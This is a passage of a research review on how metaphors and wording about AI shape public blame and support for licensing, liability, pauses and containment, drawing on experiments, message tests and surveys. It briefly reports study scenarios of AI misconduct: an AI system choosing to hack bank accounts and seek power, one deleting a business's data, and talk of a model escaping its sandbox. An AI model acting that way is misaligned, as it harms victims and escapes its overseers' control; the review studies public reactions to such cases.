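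Where the wording appears may matter more. In the Dr. A.I. story, the altered sentence described the act that students judged. Hou's participants read about AI in general and then judged unrelated incidents, all described in the same words. Similarly, metaphors in the crime experiments mattered more when the remedy echoed them. If this is right, "the monster attacked a company's servers" could affect blame for that attack, but an earlier column calling AI a monster would not.

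The difference between Hou's two versions may also have been too small. Both used terms such as "machine learning", and both groups had to rank "the AI system itself" as a possible culprit, which implies that AI is an agent regardless of which version they had read.

An AI system's actions affect blame much more clearly than the wording of a neutral description does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, people rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had only asked the system to make money and it chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. The ratings were almost the same (73 and 49) when the AI had also set its own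 goal of gaining power.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. People saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. They held the user less responsible than in the versions without a developer, but judged the AI about the same. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blame for the AI could rise without blame for anyone else falling, unlike in Hou's ranking, where one party can move up only if another moves down.

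This suggests that a story about a runaway AI agent could make people blame both the machine and its developer. But Carro and Lagnado included the developer only in the versions where the user ordered the hacking or asked for money, so they didn't test how the developer's share of the blame changes when an AI system sets its own goals, which is the case closest to the monster metaphor.

### Blame and support for liability laws

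Someone can blame an AI system and still want its developer to pay. Employers are often liable for harm that their employees cause at work, even if the employee was at fault. Strict product liability lets a victim claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. A reader who blames the AI most and the developer second might support either rule. Another reader might blame the developer most but prefer licensing, because lawsuits come too late. None of these experiments measured support for a liability law.

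One experiment shows how blaming an AI system could hurt victims in court. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers it). About 36 percent put some of the fault on the AI in at least one case.

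The jurors then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, so they had to divide the blame again. The table shows three jurors who had each first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The last column gives the deployer's payment for a loss of $100,000 if each party pays only its own share.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays |
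|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Spreads it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Moves blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 verdicts. In 73 percent of these, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. This includes verdicts in which jurors simply scaled up everybody's share. Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or the user received more than this scaling would have given them in 27 percent. An article that made jurors blame the AI could therefore reduce a victim's compensation without making anyone oppose liability.

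However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary how they described the AI, and one of their results suggests that human-like wording would have little influence. Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more human were barely more likely to blame the AI. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with seeing AI as having abilities such as planning and 0.11 with seeing it as having feelings such as pain, and neither differed reliably from zero. Petersen and Almor likewise found that a general tendency to see human traits in things didn't help predict how much responsibility students assigned to Dr. A.I. So the companion video may make AI seem more human without making people blame it more.

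The jurors' explanations show how people can agree that an AI is at fault and still disagree about the company. In the deleted-data case, one juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another gave the AI 35 percent and added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Strict product liability can make this disagreement matter less, and the European Union will apply it to AI products released from December 9, 2026. American states have no such rule specifically for AI, so in a negligence case there, the second juror's reasoning would help the victim and the first juror's would help the company.

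## Message tests by communication researchers and advocates

Campaign groups and communication consultants also test messages about AI, mainly to decide what to say. They usually compare whole messages and keep the ones that work best, so their results seldom show which part of a message mattered. But these groups tend to ask about real policies, which many academic experiments leave out.

### The metaphors FrameWorks tested

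The FrameWorks Institute is an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends explaining AI as a computer process that people design and that finds patterns in data. It also recommends the metaphors that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. Both metaphors are about unfair treatment, not the possibility that people might lose control of AI. An example of such treatment is a policing system that sends more patrols to Black neighborhoods because of past arrest records.

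The research is much older than the publication. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, the survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and the last interviews took place in August 2024. The institute also reports there that group sessions helped researchers refine the survey texts, but it dates those sessions to August 2023, five months after the surveys ended, so either a date or the description must be wrong.

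In December 2022, FrameWorks interviewed 50 people to test seven metaphors, which compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw cutting a groove. In interviews about the amplifier, people suggested remedies for bias that included more government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy lessons and notices about biased data. A metaphor can apparently help people understand a problem without making them favor one solution.

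In the six group sessions, 36 people in total discussed definitions of AI, values such as justice and civil rights, and examples of unfair decisions in health care, policing and child welfare. The sessions didn't test metaphors. The participants who had said that AI could one day take over seemed reassured to read that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to think about bias and about what humans can change, but a campaigner for containment would probably count it as a failure. The reassurance may also be misplaced, since an AI agent doesn't need to be conscious to break out of a test environment.

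The three survey waves had 7,867 participants and tested 32 texts. The first wave included "amplify" and "shred", a metaphor in which AI tears data into shreds and tapes them back together. The second had no comparable metaphor. FrameWorks labeled two of its texts "Garbage In = Garbage Out", but the texts themselves state that AI is only as good as its data and never mention garbage. The third wave included "echo", "amplify", "data mining" and a "rigged" system.

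FrameWorks asked about several policies that resemble those in the AI safety debate.

| Type of policy | Closest question | Survey waves | Metaphors in those waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Require federal approval of data before companies use it to develop AI | First | Amplify, shred |
| Ban or pause | Halt existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent assessment is complete | First and second | Amplify, shred |
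| Liability | Let citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm | Second and third | Echo, amplify, data mining, rigged system |
| Containment | None | None | None |

### What the FrameWorks results show

The graphs that FrameWorks published to support its recommendations show changes in beliefs about AI, but none shows an effect on support for a policy. Even if FrameWorks had published such an effect, it might not show which policy the metaphor had made people more likely to support, because FrameWorks averaged related answers into a single score. In the second and third waves, the policy questions covered lawsuits, audits, limits on data collection and a new federal commission.

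The echo metaphor had little effect by itself. People who read the basic echo text agreed 1.75 percent more that biased generative AI causes harm than people who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another echo text, which added that powerful people have most of the control in society, raised agreement by 6.5 percent. Both texts used the metaphor, so the larger effect more likely came from the passage about power. FrameWorks also tested "amplify" with the same passage, but the published graphs compare each text only with the control group, so they don't directly show whether "echo" works better than "amplify".

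The amplify metaphor lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent. It also raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6 percent, though this met only FrameWorks' looser standard for a "marginal" effect. Part of the first result may reflect reading comprehension, because people answered questions about whether AI is biased just after spending at least 30 seconds reading that AI can amplify bias.

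Some of the effects may also be due to chance. The third wave compared 14 texts with a control group on at least five sets of questions, for at least 70 comparisons. If none of the texts had an effect, about three or four comparisons would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold, and about seven would pass the looser 10 percent one. The supplement doesn't describe a correction for multiple comparisons. With about 225 people per text, the surveys could also miss effects smaller than a d of about 0.26, and most effects of wording on policy support are smaller than that.

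### Kendall-Taylor's advice

FrameWorks' chief executive, Nat Kendall-Taylor, gave broader advice in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an essay published on December 3, 2026. He argues that supporters of regulation often weaken their case by describing AI as unstoppable. He objects equally to stories of utopia and apocalypse, because both present the future as settled. He advises campaigners to say instead that people make AI products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can control the industry.

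Kendall-Taylor also expects human-like language, such as talk of rogue agents, to make people favor containment over rules for developers. When people attribute emotions and motives to AI agents, he writes, they propose to "get them out, keep them out, punish them" instead of examining and regulating the companies. But containment can also be a rule for developers, such as a law requiring a company to keep its models off the internet.

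The survey results support part of this advice. Two texts about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4 and 6 percent, though one effect was marginal. But none of the 32 texts described AI as unstoppable, as good or evil, or as a Terminator, so the surveys can't show that such stories reduce demand for regulation. Hou's experiment, which did vary human-like language, found little or no effect on whom people held responsible, though participants weren't asked about containment.

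FrameWorks asked people how confident they were that the government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. Those answers would help test Kendall-Taylor's claim that people need a stronger sense of control, but the published graphs don't include them. He also writes that the recommended messages shift thinking "across party lines", but the graphs don't show results for Republicans and Democrats separately. His advice may still be right, because someone who thinks nothing can be done about AI has little reason to support a law.

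### Fear, hope and belief in a remedy

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested something close to this idea on 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article, while three other groups each read a different article warning that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

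The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause.

All three articles, however, raised support for regulation, and the hopeful one produced the highest average. The differences between them were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. With about 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more.

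The student borrowed the policy questions from an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. The regulation question compared a possible AI agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Every participant read this analogy, so the study can't show how much it added to support.

People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article may have kept up with the fearful one because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. A simple calculation shows why belief in a remedy can matter so much. Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks a new agency would prevent one catastrophe in 20:

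reduction in risk = 10% × 5% = 0.5 percentage points

A reader might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and expect a proposed safety agency to prevent 5 percent of catastrophes. If a frightening article doubles the perceived risk to 20 percent, the reader would expect the agency to reduce it by 1 percentage point. If another article leaves the perceived risk at 10 percent but persuades the reader that the agency would prevent half of all catastrophes, the expected reduction is 5 points. Few people make such calculations, but a warning gives them little reason to support a law that they expect to fail.

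Support for a pause may depend less on trust in a regulator than support for an AI agency does, since the main appeal of a pause is that developers stop for a while. In the Oxford study, people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause. They may have thought safety work was already succeeding, so stopping was unnecessary. A message about progress in safety research could therefore help a campaign for an AI agency but hurt a campaign for a pause.

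These explanations rest partly on correlations, because the student randomly assigned the articles but not people's feelings or their confidence in regulation. Someone who already favored an AI agency would probably also say it would work. The student also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether current policy was adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that campaigners may need to persuade people both that current rules are too weak and that new ones would work.

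### Wording a question about a pause

An early test by the polling company YouGov found that wording made little difference to support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 American citizens one of three questions. The first simply asked whether they supported a pause. The second mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one in a letter, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third also gave the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

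Support was 57 percent with the plain question, 61 percent with the warning and 60 percent with both sides. About 333 people saw each version, so a difference of less than about 7 points could plausibly be due to chance. The warning was an emphasis frame without a metaphor.

YouGov had used the second wording in a larger poll earlier that month and found 69 percent support. Support under the same wording differed by 8 points between the two polls, twice the difference between the plain question and the warning. The open letter was more recent news during the earlier poll, which also included a question about AI overtaking human intelligence before the question about support.

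In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found majority support each time, from 59 to 78 percent. When it offered a choice between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, 68 percent preferred the formal review. When it asked about formal review before release without offering an alternative, 65 percent supported it. The two questions had different formats, so the 3-point gap may have nothing to do with the drug analogy.

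In the same survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The phrase makes a difficult engineering problem sound as simple as a household switch. Respondents weren't told whether it would cut power to a data center, block access to a model or do something else, and they weren't given a cost. The result shows broad support for being able to stop AI, but not for any particular containment law.

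### A real incident in place of a warning

Focus groups held in July and August 2026 suggest that an actual event can make a danger more believable than an expert's warning. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes the two rounds of groups. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script calling for safety guardrails and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

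The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script told the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants themselves then brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and other films. The script may have encouraged this by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction.

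The improvement could have other causes, since Engagious changed other parts of the script and no comparison group heard the new script without the attack. Everyone heard about guardrails, a "kill switch" and a model escaping its "sandbox", so the test can't show whether these metaphors helped.

In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies, which included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Engagious made the danger more believable, but these participants still needed to be convinced that the policies would work.

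### Tests by people with a cause

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults in 2026. The group reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that arguments about the environment most increased people's willingness to act and that extinction ranked last, as it did in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Anger was more strongly linked to action than fear was.

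*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some of the scores: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. The highest score is exactly 100, so the scores are probably relative rather than percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of behavior than a stated intention, but it doesn't show whether the signer wanted licensing, liability or a ban.

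The post argues that events confirm the ranking. About 300 people attended the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a Pennsylvania data center collected over 1,800 signatures. But attending a protest takes more effort than signing a petition, and the data center's opponents had a local project to stop, so the comparison can't show that the extinction argument caused the difference.

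Social Change Lab has an interest in how people use its results. In its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. The ZNetwork article urges climate funders to support campaigns against data centers. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, and according to the forum post, the Lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

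People who want to promote AI also run message tests. For *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026), Teneo, a consultancy, ran a randomized survey of 2,004 British adults and found that a promise of shorter National Health Service waiting times was more persuasive than dramatic visions of how AI would transform society. Social Change Lab, which had the opposite aim, also found practical, familiar consequences more persuasive than grand ones.

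Some message tests measure appeal rather than persuasion. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* showed American voters quotes from public figures, without naming the speakers, and asked which they found most compelling. People may like a quote because it expresses what they already believe, so a popular quote won't necessarily change anyone's mind.

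Tests based on a single reading also miss much of what happens in a campaign. People may hear "guardrails" or "the race with China" for months, often alongside an opponent's reply. Repetition could strengthen or weaken a metaphor's effect, and an effect measured minutes after reading may disappear within a week. Social Change Lab acknowledges in its funding application that messages that work in an experiment may fail to mobilize people outside it. Researchers could design a better test by repeating the messages over several weeks, including opposing ones, and asking about the same policies again a month later.

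## Surveys of the metaphors people choose for themselves

Survey researchers can ask people for their own metaphors for AI. The answers show which images people already have in mind, so a campaigner can tell which ones a message would reinforce or contradict. They are much less useful for finding out whether a metaphor changes anyone's views on policy. Experiments and message tests examine this by giving people a metaphor and measuring how their opinions change.

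### What Americans compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected metaphors from about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the 16 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants were asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

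The researchers sorted the answers in three steps. First, a program converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers, and another program used these to find 50 groups of similar answers, which covered about 80 percent of the total. Second, the researchers read the groups and merged any that expressed the same idea. For example, answers about stringing ideas together and about a chef combining ingredients both went into a group called "synthesizer". This left 20 groups, which they call dominant metaphors. Third, they added each ungrouped answer to the group it most resembled if the match was close enough, which raised the share of answers with a group to 90 percent.

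The table shows seven of the 20 groups.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | What the group includes | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Calculators, engines, hammers, Swiss Army knives | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | Minds that think and reason | No clear change |
| Robot | 8% | Robots, including the Terminator | Rose |
| Genie | 4% | Genies, wizards, fortune tellers | No clear change |
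| Animal | 2% | Mostly pets and dogs in training | No clear change |
| God | 1% | All-knowing or ever-present beings | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | Plagiarists and stealers of jobs | No clear change |

These shares depend partly on how the researchers merged the groups. If they had combined genies, gods and folklore characters into one supernatural group, that group would have made up about 6 percent of the answers.

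None of the 20 groups is about Frankenstein's monster, Pandora's box, an arms race or nuclear weapons. Any such answers would be in other groups or among the 10 percent without a group, but they can't have been common. This may be partly because the question asked how AI works. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control might still say it works like a search engine.

The people who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of its seemingly magical abilities, rather than the lamp or a badly worded wish. Most of the animals people compared AI to were tame, although one person chose a "tame wolf" that could be dangerous. So a columnist who calls AI a genie or a beast can't assume that readers already associate the comparison with danger.

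### More human and warmer

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. A language model estimated which pronoun was most likely to fit the sentence:

human-likeness = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

"He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like, while "library" scores below zero. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30 to 40 percent of answers would be about that large. People compared AI more often to a friend, teacher or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

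The warmth of the metaphors rose by 41 percent, while their competence fell by 8 percent. Another program estimated both by comparing each answer with lists of words that suggest warmth, coldness, competence or incompetence. Some individual ratings were odd. For example, it rated "Shoddy thief" as warm. Errors like this may matter less in an average of 1,000 answers, but they make the scores a rough measure of what people meant.

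Some of the increase may also come from changes in who took part. The share of white participants fell from 74 percent in May 2023 to 61 percent in April 2024, and participants of color tended to choose warmer and more human-like metaphors. Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, but only about one participant in ten was 55 or older, compared with nearly four in ten American adults.

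### Trust, but no question about policy

After giving their metaphors, participants answered three questions about trust in AI and five about their willingness to use it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how well they could predict these answers. They measured this with r², the share of the differences between people's answers that a statistical model accounts for, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

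The full model had an r² of 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to use AI. Cheng and colleagues say the metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" both, but more than half of each figure comes from age, gender, race, the date of the survey and how often people used AI tools. For trust, the parts add up as follows:

0.12 + 0.03 (the 20 metaphors) + 0.06 (human-likeness, warmth and competence) = 0.21

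The last three scores come from the wording of the metaphors, so the metaphors add at most 9 percentage points. Knowing which of the 20 groups a person's metaphor belongs to adds only 3 points. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Comparing AI to a genie was not among the strongest predictors.

None of the eight questions was about a law or policy. The closest one asked whether AI would be safe and secure to use. The study therefore can't show whether people who think of AI as a genie favor containment more than people who think of it as a tool. With 498 people in the genie group and 1,233 in the tool group, a question about containment could have reliably detected a difference in support of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. A survey of 1,000 people would have only about 42 in the genie group and could reliably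 detect only a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

### Pandora's box in people's own words

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. The question was part of the March 2020 survey that also tested hopeful and fearful sentences. Nearly half of the respondents gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Two coders put 13 percent of the answers under the Pandora's box frame and 9 percent under social progress, which presents a technology as a way to improve life.

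An answer could be counted in this category without mentioning a box. The category included worries about surveillance, job losses and uncertainty, as well as answers that simply called AI scary. Only 56 people, or 3 percent of the whole sample, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, so most people in the category were worried about problems that containment would do little to solve.

News coverage had the opposite balance. Brewer and colleagues checked 114 stories from the same months and found the social progress frame in 55 percent and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. People who followed technology news more closely were more likely to express either frame, so people may get both hopes and fears from the news, though they must also get some of their fears elsewhere.

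Eleven percent of people mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. But people who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to use the Pandora's box frame, and mentioning a film was not linked to support for AI. Some films also feature friendly machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*.

In the autumn of 2020, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. Support for AI had grown about 0.3 points more, on a scale from 0 to 4, among those who followed technology news almost daily than among those who rarely did. Watching science fiction made no overall difference, but its role seemed to depend on people's other habits. Among people who followed technology news regularly, the predicted score was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77,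 compared with 2.65 for those who never did.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news makes frightening films seem exaggerated, while people dwell on those films in conversation. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded the conversations. The three combinations of habits they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in support.

### Who supports slowdowns and bans

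Surveys that ask about particular policies usually measure trust and perceived risk rather than metaphors. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation averaged 4.79 across three questions. Support for bans averaged 4.71 across three others, which covered AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI.

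The bans may look slightly more popular than they are, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Average support for regulation to slow AI development was 4.90 when people rated a statement in favor of it, but their ratings of the opposite statement implied support of only 4.60. The questions on bans included no opposite statement to correct for this.

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both policies. The researchers measured it by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the participant, other Americans or future generations. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, someone whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher supported bans by 0.59 standard deviations more and a slowdown by 0.49 more. In points, the difference for bans was

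0.59 × 1.63 ≈ 0.96,

or nearly one point on the seven-point scale.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favor regulation. But on the single question about trusting governments, people with more trust were somewhat less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems more, and people who trusted either more were less likely to support a slowdown. More trust in government went with more support only among people with equal trust in companies and AI. A campaigner who looked for people who trust the government would therefore find fewer supporters than average.

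People who wanted a slowdown usually wanted bans too (a correlation of 0.64), so the survey shows little about what makes people prefer one policy over another. Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did but were no more supportive of a slowdown. The link between conservatism and support for bans became too weak to be reliable once the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey about AI that has experiences of its own. Members of the public who were politically further to the right were less supportive of governments regulating such systems now. People who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning these systems, while more religious people were more supportive of both regulation and bans.

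### Choosing between regulatory designs

Asking about policies one at a time lets people support all of them. The seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, made them choose between packages with three features, which a computer selected at random. This is one of the pairs that participants might see:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
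| What the rules should strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. A computer combined the proposals' features at random, so proposals for safety were no more likely than proposals for innovation to come from governments or to be international. So if people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

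People chose proposals for safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 percent. This understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same goal, so one of them had to win and the other to lose. The share who chose safety when the two goals differed (p) follows from

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%, so p ≈ 60%.

People also preferred rules from governments to those from technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as strong. The most popular package combined safety, government and international rules, while the least popular combined innovation, technology firms and national rules.

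Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese participants preferred national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms. In China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance.

Many of these preferences may have been weak. People chose the first proposal 56 percent of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as whether it promised safety or innovation. The researchers balanced the positions, so this tendency didn't distort the results.

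People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but perceived risk was less closely related to their views on who should make the rules and where the rules should apply. If a frightening metaphor works by making AI seem riskier, it may make people want safer AI without making them favor a particular institution. The experiment can't show whether they would favor a particular safety policy, because containment, licensing, liability and a ban could all "strengthen people's safety".

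### Ceiling effects

Even the less popular features got average ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale. People who preferred safety, for example, didn't necessarily oppose rules that promoted innovation. Support for regulation in general was higher still. Before the experiment, Americans' average answer on whether AI needs regulation was 5.40 out of 7, and the average for all seven countries was 5.28.

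High support makes a metaphor's effect harder to measure. A person who already answers 7 can't give a higher answer, however persuasive the message, which is known as a ceiling effect. Suppose a message would make everybody one point more favorable, but 40 people in 100 already answer 7. The average then rises by only 0.6 points, and the researchers underestimate the message's effect. When the average answer to a question is 5.40, there is still some room for it to rise, so a ceiling can hide part of an effect but probably not all of it.

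Yes-or-no questions can leave even less room for a metaphor to raise support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* analyzes a German survey from June 2023 in which about 90 percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The researchers estimate that even among people who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, 73 percent wanted some legal requirements. A metaphor could raise overall support by at most about 10 points, and only by winning over the people who are hardest to persuade.

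A ceiling can also make a metaphor seem to favor the wrong policy. Imagine that 85 percent of people support containment and 60 percent support licensing. An article about a genie then persuades one in five of the people who don't yet support each policy:

containment: 85 + (15 × 0.2) = 88 percent

licensing: 60 + (40 × 0.2) = 68 percent

Support for licensing rises by 8 points and support for containment by 3. A researcher who compared these gains would conclude that the genie metaphor steers people toward licensing, although the article was equally persuasive about both policies.

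Forced choices avoid much of this problem, because one proposal can gain support only if another loses it. Researchers could give half the participants an article that uses a genie metaphor and the other half a version without it, then ask everyone to choose between packages that include containment, licensing or liability. If those who read about the genie chose containment more often, the metaphor would have changed their priorities, even if nearly everyone supported all three policies. Questions that mention a drawback, such as higher prices or slower progress, also leave more room for support to rise.

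### When the opinion chooses the metaphor

An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may come to distrust AI and then start calling it a thief. In Cheng's data, this person would look the same as someone who lost trust in AI because they heard it called a thief. This problem is called reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. A third factor could also produce both the metaphor and the opinion. For example, people who use a chatbot every day may call it an assistant because it does errands for them, and trust it because it usually does them well.

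Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether metaphors affect behavior. But they suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god, and they advise developers to choose their figurative language carefully. That advice will reduce misplaced trust only if metaphors influence trust, and not if trust merely shapes which metaphors people choose.

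The survey by Brewer and colleagues offers a rare comparison between a correlation and an experiment, because both use the same people's ratings of support for AI on the same scale. Other things being equal, people who voiced the social progress frame in their own words scored 0.39 points higher than those who didn't, and people who voiced the Pandora's box frame scored 0.26 points lower, a gap of 0.65 points between the two frames. The gap was only 0.18 points between people randomly assigned to read a hopeful sentence and those assigned to read a fearful one.

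Much of the larger gap may therefore exist because people who already like or dislike AI describe it accordingly. Brewer and colleagues say they can't tell whether people used the frames as "reasons or rationalizations". But a frame someone has believed for years could also influence them more than a sentence they read once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is reverse causation.

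Surveys may also exaggerate how much policy support a frightening message would produce. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, each extra point of perceived risk went with about 0.47 points more support for a slowdown. If that link were entirely causal, a warning that raised perceived risk by 13 to 15 percent of the scale should raise support by about 6 or 7 percent. The longer warnings tested in experiments moved beliefs about AI by about 13 to 15 percent but support for regulation by only 3 or 3.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

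Statistical models with arrows between opinions don't necessarily show which causes which. The network in *Understanding support for AI regulation* has an arrow from seeing AI in the media to wanting legal requirements. About 92 percent of people who had recently come across AI in the media wanted such requirements, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. But the researchers had set the program not to draw arrows from opinions about regulation back to media use, so the network could not show whether people who want AI regulated pay more attention to news about it.

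Interviewing the same people twice helps, because a change in opinion can't cause something that happened earlier. Brewer and colleagues used their second interviews to study news, films and conversations, but their published model of how support changed leaves out the frames people voiced in March. Adding those frames would show whether people who mentioned a Pandora's box danger became less supportive afterward than others who started with the same level of support. Even then, something else about those people, such as worry about losing their jobs, could explain both the frame and the change.

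Researchers could also test directly whether people's opinions influence the metaphors they choose. They could randomly assign people to read an article that makes AI seem either dangerous or useful, without any figures of speech, and then ask them to complete "AI is like ...". If those who read the alarming article more often compared AI to threats such as wolves or thieves, their opinions would have shaped their metaphors. Metaphors could still affect opinions, since someone who chooses a metaphor because of an opinion may hold that opinion more firmly after repeating the metaphor.

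## Metaphors among lawmakers, courts and officials

A metaphor can affect policy without changing public opinion if it persuades the people who write and apply the rules. A senator who thinks of AI as a race, or a judge who thinks of a chatbot as a publisher, may affect policy more than thousands of newspaper readers. But researchers can seldom run experiments on senators and judges, so they rely mostly on hearing transcripts, court rulings and speeches. From these they can learn which metaphors an official used, when, and what reasons the official gave for a decision, but not whether a different metaphor would have changed that decision.

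### Where analogies enter lawmaking

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas describes five stages through which analogies reach the law. They first influence what people invent and fund. Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels", for example, may have kept engineers and investors interested after General Motors canceled its electric car. Analogies then influence which researchers study a technology, and later whether its risks get onto the political agenda. During policy debates, they make some remedies seem more natural than others, as when the word "product" suggests product safety rules. Finally, they guide legislators' definitions and judges' interpretations.

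For the policy debate stage, Maas cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but later experiments found a much smaller effect or none. His case is stronger for courts, because judges in common-law countries such as the United States routinely decide new disputes by comparing them with old ones.

Maas sorts his 55 analogies for AI into five groups (his summary table actually has 56 rows).

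| Group | Rows | Examples | What one of them suggests to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
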